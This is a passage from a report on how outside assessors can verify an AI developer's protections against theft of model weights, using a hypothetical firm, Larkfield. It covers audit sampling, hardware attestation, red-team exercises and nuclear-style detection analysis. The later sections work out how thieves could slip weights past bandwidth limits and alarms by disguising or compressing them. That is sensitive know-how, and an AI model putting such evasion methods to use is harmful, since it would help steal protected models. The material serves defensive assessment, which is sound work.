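Anthropic searched all its runs, but an assessor can often check only a sample. Reading Larkfield's 600 log entries takes ten hours. Investigating each opening properly, by matching it to a piece of work and asking both people about it, might take half an hour, so the whole log would take 300 hours.

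Suppose a share *p* of all cases are failures and the assessor picks *n* cases at random. Each has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, so the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 5% and 59 cases, that is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. If the failure rate were 5% or higher, an assessor would therefore find 59 clean cases out of 59 less than 5% of the time. Statisticians describe such a result as ruling out a 5% failure rate at 95% confidence.

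| Random cases, all clean | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence | That rate applied to 600 openings | Time at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | About 11% | 68 openings | 12.5 hours |
| 59 | 5% | 30 openings | 29.5 hours |
| 299 | 1% | 6 openings | 149.5 hours |

Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives roughly the same rates. The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole, so checking 299 cases, half of Larkfield's log, would give stronger assurance than the table shows.

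Commercial audits commonly use samples of about 25. That is enough to show whether staff generally follow a procedure, but 25 clean cases are compatible with a rule that fails one time in ten. The formula also applies to Larkfield's first claim. If the weekly scan finds all 20 dummy copies, it could still be missing about 14% of copies like them. To bring that down to 5%, the assessor would have to hide 59 copies and the scan would have to find them all.

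The assessor should decide in advance how it will handle a failure. If it plans to tolerate one, it needs 93 cases to rule out a 5% failure rate. It can't start with 59, find a failure, and keep adding cases until the result looks better. The second claim allows no failures among the 600 openings, and even one needs an explanation, regardless of the statistical result.

Sampling is also much better for measuring routine sloppiness than for finding a theft. If one of the 600 openings was a theft, a random sample of 59 would have less than a 10% chance of including it. In Anthropic's case, a random sample of 299 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six that mattered. Testing each environment's connection would have been far more productive than reading random transcripts.

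Even a large sample can easily miss failures that cluster in one place if the sample is drawn from only a few places. Suppose that 400 of Larkfield's drives have held weights, in 20 racks of 20, and that a contractor forgot to turn on encryption in one rack. If the assessor checks 60 drives chosen at random from the whole room, it has about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the bad drives. If it saves time by checking all 60 drives in three random racks instead, the chance falls to 15%. Drives in the same rack tend to be all encrypted or all unencrypted, so the assessor learns little more from checking all 20 than from checking one.

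Rare but dangerous routes raise a similar problem. If only 12 of the 600 openings went through the backup system, and all 12 bypassed the approval rule, a random sample of 59 would miss every one of them about 29% of the time. The assessor can avoid this by sampling each route separately and checking every case on a route that has few. NIST's overview includes a similar idea in its grades of coverage. A *basic* sample is representative, a *focused* one adds specific items that matter to the objective, and a *comprehensive* one is "sufficiently large". It gives no sample sizes, so the assessor has to calculate them.

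This arithmetic doesn't apply if Larkfield picks the records. An honest employee trying to help will tend to pick tidy ones, and a dishonest one will avoid the theft. The assessor should check the total number of openings against the encryption system's record of key releases, number the openings, and draw the sample itself. It should then ask for the supporting evidence at short notice, so that nobody has time to tidy it up. If Larkfield cannot produce the evidence for a case, the assessor should count that case as a failure and not replace it, because allowing replacements would let Larkfield influence which cases are checked.

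### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

Larkfield's business customers may already have asked it for proof of good security, and it may have a report or certificate to show them. Accounting firms write one kind of report, called SOC 2, under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Certification bodies audit companies against ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

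| | What the auditor examines | Period | What a clean result would tell Larkfield's assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The company's description of its system, and whether the controls have a suitable design | A single date | The two-person rule existed that day and was a reasonable design |
| SOC 2 Type II | The same, and whether the controls operated effectively | A past period, often six to twelve months | The rule generally worked over that period, judging from the auditor's tests |
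| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether the company has a working system for identifying risks, choosing controls and reviewing them | A three-year certificate, with periodic follow-up audits | Larkfield has an orderly way of deciding how to protect its weights |

In this report's terms, Type I covers design effectiveness and Type II adds operating effectiveness, but neither covers sufficiency. A SOC 2 auditor judges the controls against general criteria and the company's commitments to its customers. The criteria don't specify an attacker such as ten criminals with $1 million and 180 days. Larkfield could in principle add its objective to its commitments to customers, but the accounting firm would then need people who could judge whether the controls achieve it, and might reasonably decline the job.

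ISO/IEC 27001 leaves even more to the company, which sets its own criteria for the risks it will accept. A developer that assessed the risk of theft by a criminal group, recorded it properly and accepted it could still be certified.

The company also sets the boundaries of the audit. If Larkfield's SOC 2 report covers only the service it sells to customers, it excludes the research team's servers and any copy of the weights on them. A reader who sees only the SOC 2 logo on Larkfield's website can't tell that these were excluded.

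These audits can still save an assessor a lot of work. Larkfield's assessor might rely on a Type II report for routine matters, such as whether the company closes the accounts of people who leave, if the report covers the right systems and dates. The assessor should also read the list of exceptions, where the auditor records controls that failed a test, and look for the sample sizes.

### Hardware attestation

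The checks described so far cover the past or the day of the assessor's visit. With hardware attestation, the assessor can check remotely which software a machine is running now. When the machine starts, a secure chip computes hashes of the firmware and of the program that the machine loads. It signs the hashes with a secret key that nobody can extract from the chip. The assessor uses the manufacturer's public key to check the signature, then compares the hashes with those of software versions it trusts.

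Larkfield's assessor could read the approval system's source code, build the program from it and note the program's hash. Every day after that, the assessor could request a signed statement from the chip, including a new random number in each request so that Larkfield could not send back an old answer. If an engineer had replaced the program with one that skipped the second approval, the hash in the statement would differ from the one the assessor had noted.

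*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique to let an auditor test a model when neither side trusts the other. The developer doesn't want to reveal the model's weights, and the auditor doesn't want to reveal the test questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. Both sides encrypt their material and send it to an *enclave*, a sealed part of a computer that even its operator cannot see into. Before sending anything, they check a signed statement that the enclave is running the agreed software. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result, with a signed statement linking it to hashes of the model and the test. Users can later check that the model answering their questions is the one the auditor tested.

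The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights rounded to 4 bits each, on Amazon's enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard tests and compared it with an unrounded copy running on a graphics processor, the usual hardware for AI.

| | Rounded model in the enclave | Rounded model on the same number of ordinary processor cores, no enclave | Full model on a graphics processor |
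|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself had little effect on the answers. Most of the lost accuracy came from using a rounded model to fit the enclave's limited memory. The main obstacles are cost and speed. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but by its own prices that figure is for ordinary processors without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of a graphics processor.

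Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics processors with built-in enclaves could cut the overhead to about five times. But those enclaves could not yet span several processors, and a frontier model needs many. At 16 bits each, Larkfield's weights would number about 500 billion, more than 60 times as many as in the prototype. Checking the approval system would be far easier because it is an ordinary program that needs little computing power.

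Attestation shows which program is running but not whether that program is secure. If the assessor missed a flaw in the approval system's source code, the chip will still confirm that Larkfield is running the flawed version. The hashes may also not cover settings that the program loads after it starts. If the two-person rule is one of those settings, an engineer could switch it off without changing the hash. The assessor can ask Larkfield to build the rule into the program or to include the current settings in each signed statement.

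The outsider also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, or Amazon in the prototype's case. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which signature to believe. But then each maker's enclave holds the secrets, so a flaw in any one could leak the weights.

The most important gap for Larkfield is that attestation covers only the machines that take part in it. The approval server could send a correct statement every day while a copy of the weights sat on a rented server that had never sent one.

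## Testing the controls by attack

An assessor who tests controls one at a time checks only for the failures they have thought of. A thief looks for the failures the assessor missed, and may combine two weaknesses that seem harmless separately. The Frontier Model Forum notes in a report on safeguards for frontier models that testing controls in combination can expose flaws that arise even when each part works correctly alone. This is why Larkfield's third claim depends on a red team.

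### Choices to make before the test

Under the third claim, five people have 30 working days for the test and start from an ordinary employee's laptop. Larkfield and its assessor still have to agree on the rest of the design, and every choice rules out some kind of evidence.

| Choice | Larkfield's answer | What the test cannot show as a result |
|---|---|---|
| What the team knows | Network diagrams and the source code of the approval system | How long outsiders would need to work these out |
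| Where it starts | An ordinary employee's laptop and account | Whether staff fall for tricks or bribes |
| Who is told | Three managers, but not the security staff | How the security staff perform when they expect an attack |
| Budget | 150 person-days | What the other 1,650 person-days in the objective might achieve |
| Target | A dummy file with the same protection as the weights | Whether thieves could get 250 GB out of the building |
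| When it stops | The team reads the file, the time runs out, or customers lose service | What a more patient thief would find |

Giving the red team source code makes sense, although Larkfield might complain that it makes the test unfair. Time is usually the scarcest resource in a test, and sharing information saves it. The criminal group has 180 days to study the network, while the red team has only 30 days and would waste much of them doing the same. The objective also allows the group to bribe an employee, who could supply some of the same information.

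Security staff who knew the dates of the test attack would watch more closely than usual. But if nobody at Larkfield knew, someone might call the police or disconnect paying customers. The usual compromise is to tell only a few managers, who can step in once the staff have reacted.

The two sides also need a rule for what happens when the defenders catch the team. It is better to record when and how the defenders noticed, credit them for it, and let the team continue from the same point, because ending the test at the first alarm would leave everything behind it untested. The team should stop at once, however, if it finds signs of a real intruder.

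The budget should also specify the team's tools. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human operating them, so the number of people and days no longer fully describes an attacker's effort. If a criminal group could rent capable AI agents for $1 million, Larkfield's red team should be able to use them too.

### Threat-led testing of banks

Financial regulators have the most developed model for this kind of test. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, short for Threat Intelligence-based Ethical Red Teaming. In both schemes, testers attack a bank's live systems. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms selected by their regulators to undergo such a test, generally at least every three years.

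The tests are *threat-led*, meaning that the red team imitates the attackers most likely to target that particular bank. CBEST has four phases (initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure). TIBER-EU groups the middle two into a single testing phase, but the work follows much the same order:

1. *Preparation.* A small control team inside the bank, whose members are the only staff who know about the test, agrees the scope with the authority. It chooses the functions that the bank can't do without and sets targets, called flags, for the red team to reach.
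2. *Threat intelligence.* An outside firm studies who would attack the bank, what they want and how they work, then turns its findings into scenarios.
3. *Attack.* The red team carries out the scenarios over at least 12 weeks under the EU rules. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a login that it failed to obtain, so that it can test the next defence.
4. *Closure.* The red team and the defenders each write an account of what happened and go through the attack together. The bank then plans its repairs, and the authority attests that the test followed the rules.

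Five people working full time for 12 weeks is 300 person-days, twice what Larkfield has paid for. Larkfield could still copy most of the procedure. Its three managers would be the control team, the dummy file would be the flag, and the mitigation objective would supply part of the threat intelligence because it already describes the adversary.

The rest would be harder to reproduce. Banks have suffered many thefts that an intelligence firm can study, but there are few public cases of stolen model weights, so scenarios for Larkfield would involve more guesswork. Larkfield also has no central bank to supervise the test and stop the company from narrowing the scope to what it is comfortable having tested.

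The attestation a bank receives from the authority confirms that it underwent a proper test, which has no pass or fail result. A bank can receive the attestation even if the red team reached every flag. If an AI developer advertised "a TIBER-style test", readers would therefore not learn how well it did.

### What a success or a failure proves

If the red team starts from the laptop and reads the dummy file, Larkfield's third claim is false, however many earlier teams failed. The result applies only to that route, so it doesn't show whether there are stray copies or whether a stolen drive is readable.

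A success that depended on a leg-up is weaker evidence than an unaided one. If the managers gave the team an administrator's password on day 20, the team's success shows that the later defences are weak, but not that thieves would have reached those defences. The assessor then has to judge whether the named adversary could have obtained the password some other way.

The claim will still need a full test after Larkfield fixes the flaw and the team confirms the fix, even though Larkfield will want to mark the claim as passed at that point. A team that got in on day 12 had no reason to spend the remaining 18 days looking for other ways in.

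Failed attacks are much harder to interpret. Suppose that three independent teams, each with all the resources of the named adversary, try to steal the weights and fail. If the true chance of success is *p*, the chance of three failures is (1 − *p*)³, which is 5% when *p* is 63%. Three failures therefore do not rule out, at 95% confidence, an adversary that would succeed in nearly two attempts out of three.

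Larkfield's objective allows attackers a 5% chance of success. Showing by attack alone that the controls meet it would take 59 independent failed attempts at 1,800 person-days each, or 106,200 person-days. That is about 480 people working for a year, at a company with 600 employees. Repeating the test with the same team would take less work, but the attempts would not be independent, because the team would probably miss the same things each time.

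Larkfield can afford one attempt, with a twelfth of the adversary's effort. If that attempt failed, it would prove little about the system's security. The table illustrates this by assuming that every person-day has the same chance of producing a break-in. It compares a weak system, which the named adversary would beat half the time, with one that just meets the objective, which the adversary would beat 5% of the time. The last column also assumes that the assessor initially thought the two equally likely.

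| Red team's effort | Chance that it fails against the weak system | Chance that it fails against the adequate system | Assessor's probability that the system is weak, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 person-days | 94% | 99.6% | 49% |
| 600 person-days | 79% | 98% | 45% |
| 1,800 person-days | 50% | 95% | 34% |

After 150 person-days without success, the assessor has almost no more reason to trust Larkfield than before, so a month of attacks is a poor way to confirm good security. It is a reasonable way to detect very bad security. In this simple model, the same team would have about a 44% chance of getting past defences so poor that the adversary would win 999 times in 1,000. Real attacks don't follow the model, since teams find the easy flaws first and some break-ins need months of preparation.

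### Making a failed attack more informative

Inside information lets an assessor learn more from a failed attack without paying for 1,800 person-days. If it made each of the team's days worth four of an outsider's, 150 person-days would count as 600. Four is only an illustration, and the assessor would have to defend the multiplier it used. The team can help by recording how long it would have taken to discover what Larkfield told it.

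The routes a team tests matter as much as how hard it tries. Larkfield relies on its third claim for two routes of attack, a stolen laptop and a break-in through the public service. A team that starts from a laptop tests the separate network around the weights but doesn't learn how an attacker might reach that network from the public service. The assessor should either give the team some days to attack from the public service or say that nobody has tested that route.

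The team's log may be more useful than its result. Suppose the log shows that the team spent 90 of its 150 person-days trying to cross into the separate network, and the login keys stopped every attempt. It spent 45 on the approval system and found a serious flaw, which Larkfield had happened to fix eight days earlier. It spent the other 15 on the public service and ran out of time. The team failed in all three cases, but only the first is fair evidence that a control works. The second attack would have succeeded two weeks earlier, and the third is hardly evidence at all because the team didn't have time to finish.

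Near misses also show how many defences an attacker would have to beat. If the team is stuck at the first barrier for 25 days, is then helped past it, and reaches the dummy file two days later, Larkfield's security on that route depends almost entirely on that one control.

The assessor can also test the attacking team by planting five weaknesses of varying difficulty in a replica of the system that holds no model weights and counting how many the team finds. If the team finds only one, its failure to break into the real system is weak evidence that the system is secure.

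### Published reviews of two private AI services

Some of the fullest public accounts of outsiders testing a large company's AI systems concern users' data, not model weights. Google and Meta wanted to offer AI features that are too demanding to run on a phone, such as summarising unread messages, without letting their own staff read what users send. Both run the models in enclaves, the sealed parts of computers described earlier, and use signed statements from the chips to show that the right software is running.

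Google hired NCC Group, a British security firm, which reported its findings in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025). Meta hired two firms to assess WhatsApp's Private Processing. The American firm Trail of Bits wrote *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), and NCC Group wrote *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025).

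| | Anderson and colleagues on Google | Hess and colleagues on WhatsApp | Bakos Lang and colleagues on WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated objective | The same privacy for data in the cloud as on the phone | Nobody else can read the data, Meta included; tampering stops the system or becomes public | Seven assurances, including that Meta staff with physical access cannot read the data |
| Effort | 100 person-days, 15 of them on the public report | 12 engineer-weeks (about 60 person-days), plus 5 days checking fixes | 115 person-days |
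| Access | Remote; documents, directions to the code, a shared screen | All source code, documents and the deployed machines | Remote; source code and test versions of the system |
| Main methods | Reading designs, code and settings | Reading code, and attacking the running system from altered host software | Reading code, with some live tests |
| Findings | 3 medium, 4 low, 4 informational | 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational | 3 medium, 14 low, 4 informational |
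| Fixes | All 11 marked only as "Reported" | 16 resolved, 4 partly resolved, 8 unresolved | 16 fixed, 1 not fixed, 4 accepted as risks |
| Main exclusions | The AMD-based enclave platform, the phone apps | Physical attacks on chips, suppliers' software, planned features | Suppliers' services and procedures, outside code that the system uses |

None of these was a red-team exercise against defenders who didn't know about it. Trail of Bits came closest by acting as a hostile insider who controls the machine around the enclave and trying to influence what happened inside.

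Most of the high-severity findings were ways for a machine to pass the phone's check while doing something the check should have ruled out. The signed statement covered the machine's software but not some of the settings and hardware descriptions that the machine loaded. An insider at Meta could have altered these to expose users' messages, and the statement would still have looked correct. The statement also contained no timestamp or random number from the phone, so an attacker who compromised one enclave could have reused its old statement indefinitely. The phone also relied on the machine's own report that it had the latest security updates. Three medium-severity flaws could have let insiders single out a particular user.

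*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) says that Meta could have caught many of the flaws through *negative testing*, which means checking what happens when a component misbehaves or receives malicious input. Larkfield's six attempts to open a dummy file against the rules are tests of this kind.

The same article describes several vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model, "all of which Meta has patched". That claim does not extend to all eight high-severity findings, two of which Meta had only partly resolved by the firm's own count. Outsiders still could not rebuild the software from public code to confirm what it does, and a signed statement did not fully prove that the chip came from a trustworthy source. Meta now publishes the identities of its authorised machines in an outside log and considers that sufficient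 protection.

Trail of Bits checked Meta's fixes itself, mainly in April and May 2025, so readers don't have to rely on Meta for the counts of resolved findings. NCC Group also retested Meta's fixes. It did not confirm Google's repairs, and the public report repeats Google's statements that it was working on the problems or had fixed some of them.

### How the conclusions compare with the objectives

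In *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), Meta says it aims to build an environment in which no one, including Meta and WhatsApp, can access the messages. Bakos Lang and colleagues praise the work as close to the best currently possible, but conclude that users must still trust Meta in several ways. For example, they must trust it not to put malicious behaviour into the parts that aren't open source, and not to collude with either of the two internet companies that help run the system. Bakos Lang and colleagues also graded some flaws differently from Trail of Bits.

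Anderson and colleagues also limit their findings to certain attackers. They conclude that Google gives users strong protection against malicious insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose the data if it decided to. They consider this unavoidable because Google designs the chips that process the data. They know of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google left out.

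The consultants also disclose what they took on trust. Google had turned off the feature that saves a program's memory when it crashes, since the saved file might contain users' data. The consultants had no permission to check this directly, so Google shared a screen, crashed three programs and showed that no file appeared. The consultants could not confirm that only those three programs handle raw user data. They did what they call a "light-touch" review of more than 370 connections to other Google services, and some of the links to explanations of those services were broken.

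Google's technical brief says that an external auditor "validated that our system design meets strict privacy and security guidelines". This claim is about the system's design. NCC Group read code and settings, but it also advised Google to carry out dynamic testing, in which testers work on the running system, to confirm that the controls do what the design requires. The review is therefore much stronger evidence of design effectiveness than of operating effectiveness.

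Google has allowed such testing elsewhere, on Confidential Space, its service for processing sensitive data in isolation. For NCC Group's *Public Report* on the service, consultants mainly tested the running system in a production environment.

### From users' messages to model weights

An enclave that hides messages from the staff who run a server could also protect a model's weights while the model is answering customers. RAND's list for SL4 includes encrypting weights even while they are in use, and an assessor checking that control would look for the same kinds of flaw. If Larkfield's servers released the weights to any machine that presented a correct signed statement, settings the statement didn't cover or an old statement that could be reused would be as dangerous for Larkfield as they were for WhatsApp's users.

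The unresolved question about chips matters even more, because a thief who extracted the secret key from one genuine chip could make another machine look like a proper enclave. Larkfield would therefore need a list of its own chips and a record of who had handled them. Trail of Bits recommends both to Meta, along with seals or other physical protection that would reveal tampering. It did not attempt physical attacks, but Larkfield's assessor couldn't leave them out so easily, because Larkfield rents its data centre and its objective includes defending against a criminal group with $1 million and an employee's help.

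Weights are easier to protect than private messages in some ways. The hardest adversary for a private messaging service is the company that runs it, but Larkfield already owns its weights and has no reason to steal them. Larkfield wants protection against insiders, but not against the whole company. That level of protection left a gap in Google's case. Weights are also far larger than messages, so a limit on outgoing data helps.

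In other respects they are harder. The two services try to delete each user's data as soon as they answer the request, and no employee needs to read it. Larkfield keeps its weights for as long as it uses the model, backs them up, and lets 40 employees open them for research. An enclave can't protect a copy that a researcher has legitimately taken out of it. Reviews of this kind would help Larkfield's assessor with tampered software and, in part, with break-ins through the public service. They would reveal little about forgotten copies or drives carried out of the data centre.

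The scope set by Hess and colleagues includes one scenario about weights, in which a Meta engineer or an outside supplier leaks those of a proprietary model. None of the titles of the 28 findings mentions such a leak, but this is weak evidence that the weights were safe. The consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on a system built to protect messages, and an engineer could copy the weights before they reached an enclave.

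### What developers disclose about attacks on their weights

RAND's list for SL3 includes attack tests by an elite outside team, so any developer that says it has completed the list should have commissioned such tests. Few details of them are public. OpenAI announced in March 2025 that SpecterOps, a security firm, was running simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems. It did not disclose the budget, the starting point, the results or whether the team was trying to reach the weights. Google's framework mentions penetration testing of its infrastructure, but not who does it or what they found.

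Developers write much more about red teams that try to make a model misbehave than about those that try to steal it. The Frontier Model Forum's report lists outside red teams and exercises between attackers and defenders as possible ways to test safeguards, but it explicitly excludes organisational security. A developer can therefore truthfully say that outside experts red-teamed its model even if no red team has tried to steal it.

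Readers also can't tell which tests a developer chose not to publish. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually give outsiders access to confidential information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. If half of all red teams could breach a developer's defences, a developer that commissioned three independent tests would have an 87.5% chance of getting at least one failed attack to publish. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of every attack test the developer ordered, including those it cancelled.

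Larkfield could publish much of what readers need without giving a thief much help. This includes how many person-days the test took, where the team started, whether the security staff knew about it, which broad routes the team tried, whether it reached the dummy file, and whether anyone retested the fixes. Larkfield would have to keep the team's log confidential, because thieves could use its list of near misses to decide where to begin.

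## Deciding whether the controls are sufficient

Even if all five of Larkfield's claims pass, the assessor still has to decide whether the controls together limit a criminal group or a single insider to a 5% chance of stealing the weights. The three main ways to decide this prove different things.

| Method | What a good result proves | Where it fails | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with a control list | The developer has the listed controls | The list may not suit the attacker or the site | Government buyers, and regulators that prescribe specific measures |
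| Assurance case (a structured argument from evidence to objective) | Every step of the reasoning is open to challenge, and reviewers found no gap | A convincing argument can rest on a false assumption | Safety engineers, and some AI developers for their models' safeguards |
| Quantitative estimate | The chance of theft is below the limit, if the model and its inputs are right | The inputs may be guesses, and the model may omit the failure that matters | Nuclear sites |

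### Compliance with a list

Checking a list is quick, and two assessors should get the same answer, but nuclear security specialists have long known that it doesn't ensure the protection works. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, has spent decades designing protection for nuclear sites. Its training slides, *Physical Protection 101* (2008), describe compliance as easy to apply and measure, but list its disadvantage as "No assurance of desired performance". The International Atomic Energy Agency's draft *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2022) takes a similar view. It accepts checklists for determining compliance, but considers them limited for determining whether protection is effective. For the most dangerous materials, it calls for performance tests, alone or combined with a checklist. The agency published the final guidance in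 2025.

Several groups have been writing control lists for AI since 2025. The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is the most demanding. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST, the US standards institute, develop voluntary standards against tampering with models, including protections for SL4 and SL5. NIST released a draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), government buyers may write the analysis's baselines into contracts once the analysis is final.

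Lists of security controls for ordinary data centres leave gaps when applied to AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods used in ordinary companies may not be feasible at the volume of data AI systems handle. It also finds that few of these lists require enough protection against electronic emissions, which spies can pick up from outside a building. Like the SL5 Task Force, it recommends adding AI requirements to a proven list.

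The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues also illustrates why a list of controls can't by itself show that security is sufficient. The draft requires hardware that caps how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights, so that theft stays infeasible even if nobody notices the attempt. But it gives no figure for the cap, which each developer sets according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects, so that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long. The control also assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and the draft calls for other controls where they aren't.

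An auditor with a checklist could confirm that a cap exists, but judging whether it is low enough requires calculating how long a theft would take.

### A structured argument

An *assurance case* starts from the objective, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. It also explains why the smaller claims are enough together and what they assume. Engineers call it a safety case when the objective is safety. Part of Larkfield's might look like this:

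- *Claim:* Thieves who get a tampered software update onto the machines that hold the weights cannot take a usable copy within 180 days.
- *Reasoning:* The copy has to leave through the data limiter, and staff will cut the connection before 250 GB has gone.
- *Evidence:* The assessor traced every cable, the alarm sounded in every trial, and staff responded within 12 hours each time.
- *Assumptions:* No usable copy is smaller than 250 GB, the alarm recognises stolen data as unexplained, and the tampered update cannot silence the alarm.

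Larkfield's fourth pass condition tests the evidence but none of the assumptions. Writing out the argument reveals this, and a reviewer can then look for a reason each assumption might be false.

The argument also has to connect the risk from each route to the overall objective. Suppose thieves have only a 1% chance of success on each of Larkfield's six routes. A group with 180 days could try all six, and if the attempts were independent, its chance of succeeding at least once would be 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9%, which is above the 5% limit in Larkfield's objective.

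AI developers have begun to use this approach for their models' safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum cites a report that Anthropic published on its Claude 4 model. In it, Anthropic explained the design of the safeguards, why it considered the remaining risk low enough, and what had to stay true for the safeguards to keep working.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that governments might ideally restrict dangerous AI development unless an international body approved a safety case. They mostly discuss limits on computing power instead, because they thought the field understood AI safety too poorly to specify such a rule. An assurance case is easier to make for the theft of weights, because the size of the weights and the speed of the network can be measured.

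A developer usually writes the case that its own controls are sufficient, and wants the assessor to accept it. A long case can look thorough even if nobody has examined the assumption it depends on. The assessor can guard against this by giving someone who did not work on the case a few days to argue that the controls are insufficient.

### The method for nuclear sites

Nuclear security has the best-developed method for using evidence about individual controls to judge the whole system. It begins with a *design basis threat*, an official description of the attackers that a site must withstand. Larkfield's objective describes an adversary in a similar way, but Larkfield wrote its own description, whereas a nuclear operator gets one from the state. Every design basis threat includes an insider, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a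 chapter from an international training course.

The central idea is *timely detection*. A lock only delays a thief, and an alarm only helps if guards can arrive before the thief has finished. Noticing the attack, confirming that it is real and responding must therefore take less time than the thief still needs to finish. Delay before the first alarm doesn't count, because no one is responding yet.

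In a training exercise from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee, for example, thieves need 130 seconds to cross a site's perimeter, take nuclear material and leave, and guards need 50 seconds to respond.

| What the thieves have just done | Time they still need | Would an alarm now be in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the perimeter | 100 seconds | Yes |
| Got through the building's door | 75 seconds | Yes |
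| Broken into the storage room | 50 seconds | No, there is no time to spare |
| Opened the containers | 35 seconds | No |
| Left the building | 20 seconds | No |

The *critical detection point* is the last point at which an alarm would still come in time to stop the theft, which here is the building's door. A perfect sensor on the containers would not help the site stop the theft, because its alarm would come too late.

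The formula for effectiveness along one path is:

effectiveness = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

P(interruption) is the probability that the site detects the thieves at or before the critical detection point. P(neutralisation) is the probability that guards who reach the thieves in time stop them. Effectiveness is the product of the two. Suppose a sensor at the perimeter detects half of all thieves and one at the door detects 80%. If the sensors fail independently, both miss a thief 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the time, so P(interruption) is 90%. If P(neutralisation) is also 90%, effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

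Analysts repeat the calculation for every path and give the whole site the score of its weakest path. This makes sense for a raid, in which the attackers get one attempt by one route. It overstates the security of computer systems, where a group that fails on one route without being detected can try another.

Slides from Sandia National Laboratories describe multiplying a calculated P(interruption) by a P(neutralisation) from a crude computer model as a "now-discredited" method that the course used only to save time. In practice, analysts develop the path into a detailed attack plan and test it with simulations or mock battles. Sandia also examines insiders separately, both acting alone and helping outsiders, because an insider may be able to bypass some of the protection.

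The IAEA's draft leaves computer security to other guidance, so Larkfield's assessor has to adapt the method. Interruption then means noticing the theft while there is still time to cut the connection, and neutralisation means cutting the right connection and keeping the thieves out. These thieves have an advantage over burglars, who keep nothing if guards stop them inside the building. A thief who loses the connection after copying 200 GB keeps all of it and needs only another 50 GB.

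### How long it takes to copy the weights

Larkfield's alarm sounds when more than 1 GB of unexplained data leaves in 24 hours. Thieves who copied the weights openly at the full 1 MB per second would set it off in about 17 minutes. If they disguised the weights as the model's ordinary answers to customers, the alarm might not sound, and Larkfield would depend on somebody noticing that something was wrong.

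Suppose it takes 24 hours on average for someone to notice, and that the chance of this happening in the next hour is always the same. The time until someone notices then follows an exponential distribution, so the probability that nobody has noticed after *t* hours is e^(−*t*/24). This is 50% after about 17 hours and 37% after a full day.

The table compares Larkfield's limit of 1 megabyte per second, which is 8 megabits per second (Mbit/s), with two other limits it might have chosen, assuming that thieves can use the full permitted rate. The last column applies timely detection by requiring someone to notice the theft at least 12 hours before the copy is complete, since staff may take that long to cut the connection.

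| Limit | Size of the copy | Copying time | Chance that thieves finish unseen | Chance that they finish before staff can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 1 TB | 22 hours | 40% | 65% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 1 TB | 222 hours | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 250 GB | 56 hours | 10% | 16% |
| 8 Mbit/s (Larkfield) | 250 GB | 69 hours | 5.5% | 9% |

Cutting the limit from 100 to 10 Mbit/s lowers the chance of an undetected theft from 40% to 0.01%, assuming thieves copy the weights at full size. If they compress the weights fourfold first, the chance at 10 Mbit/s is 10%, about a thousand times higher, even with the same monitoring.

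At Larkfield's actual limit, the thieves have a 9% chance of finishing before staff can stop them, so P(interruption) is 91%. If staff also have a 5% chance of cutting the wrong connection or failing to keep the thieves out, P(neutralisation) is 95%. Effectiveness is then 0.91 × 0.95, or about 86%. The thieves would have a 14% chance of success, nearly three times what Larkfield's objective allows.

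Fourfold compression is also a modest assumption, since companies already compress models that much to run them cheaply. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that a thief can compress a model much further, because a stolen model doesn't have to run well straight away. The thief can repair the damage later with some additional training. The paper reports compression of sixteenfold or more with little loss of quality, though mainly on small models.

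If that were possible with Larkfield's model, a usable copy would be 62.5 GB and would take 17 hours to steal at full speed. Thieves who disguised the transfer would have about an 80% chance of finishing before staff could stop them. Without a disguise, they could still take the whole copy in 63 days by staying just under the alarm threshold of 1 GB a day.

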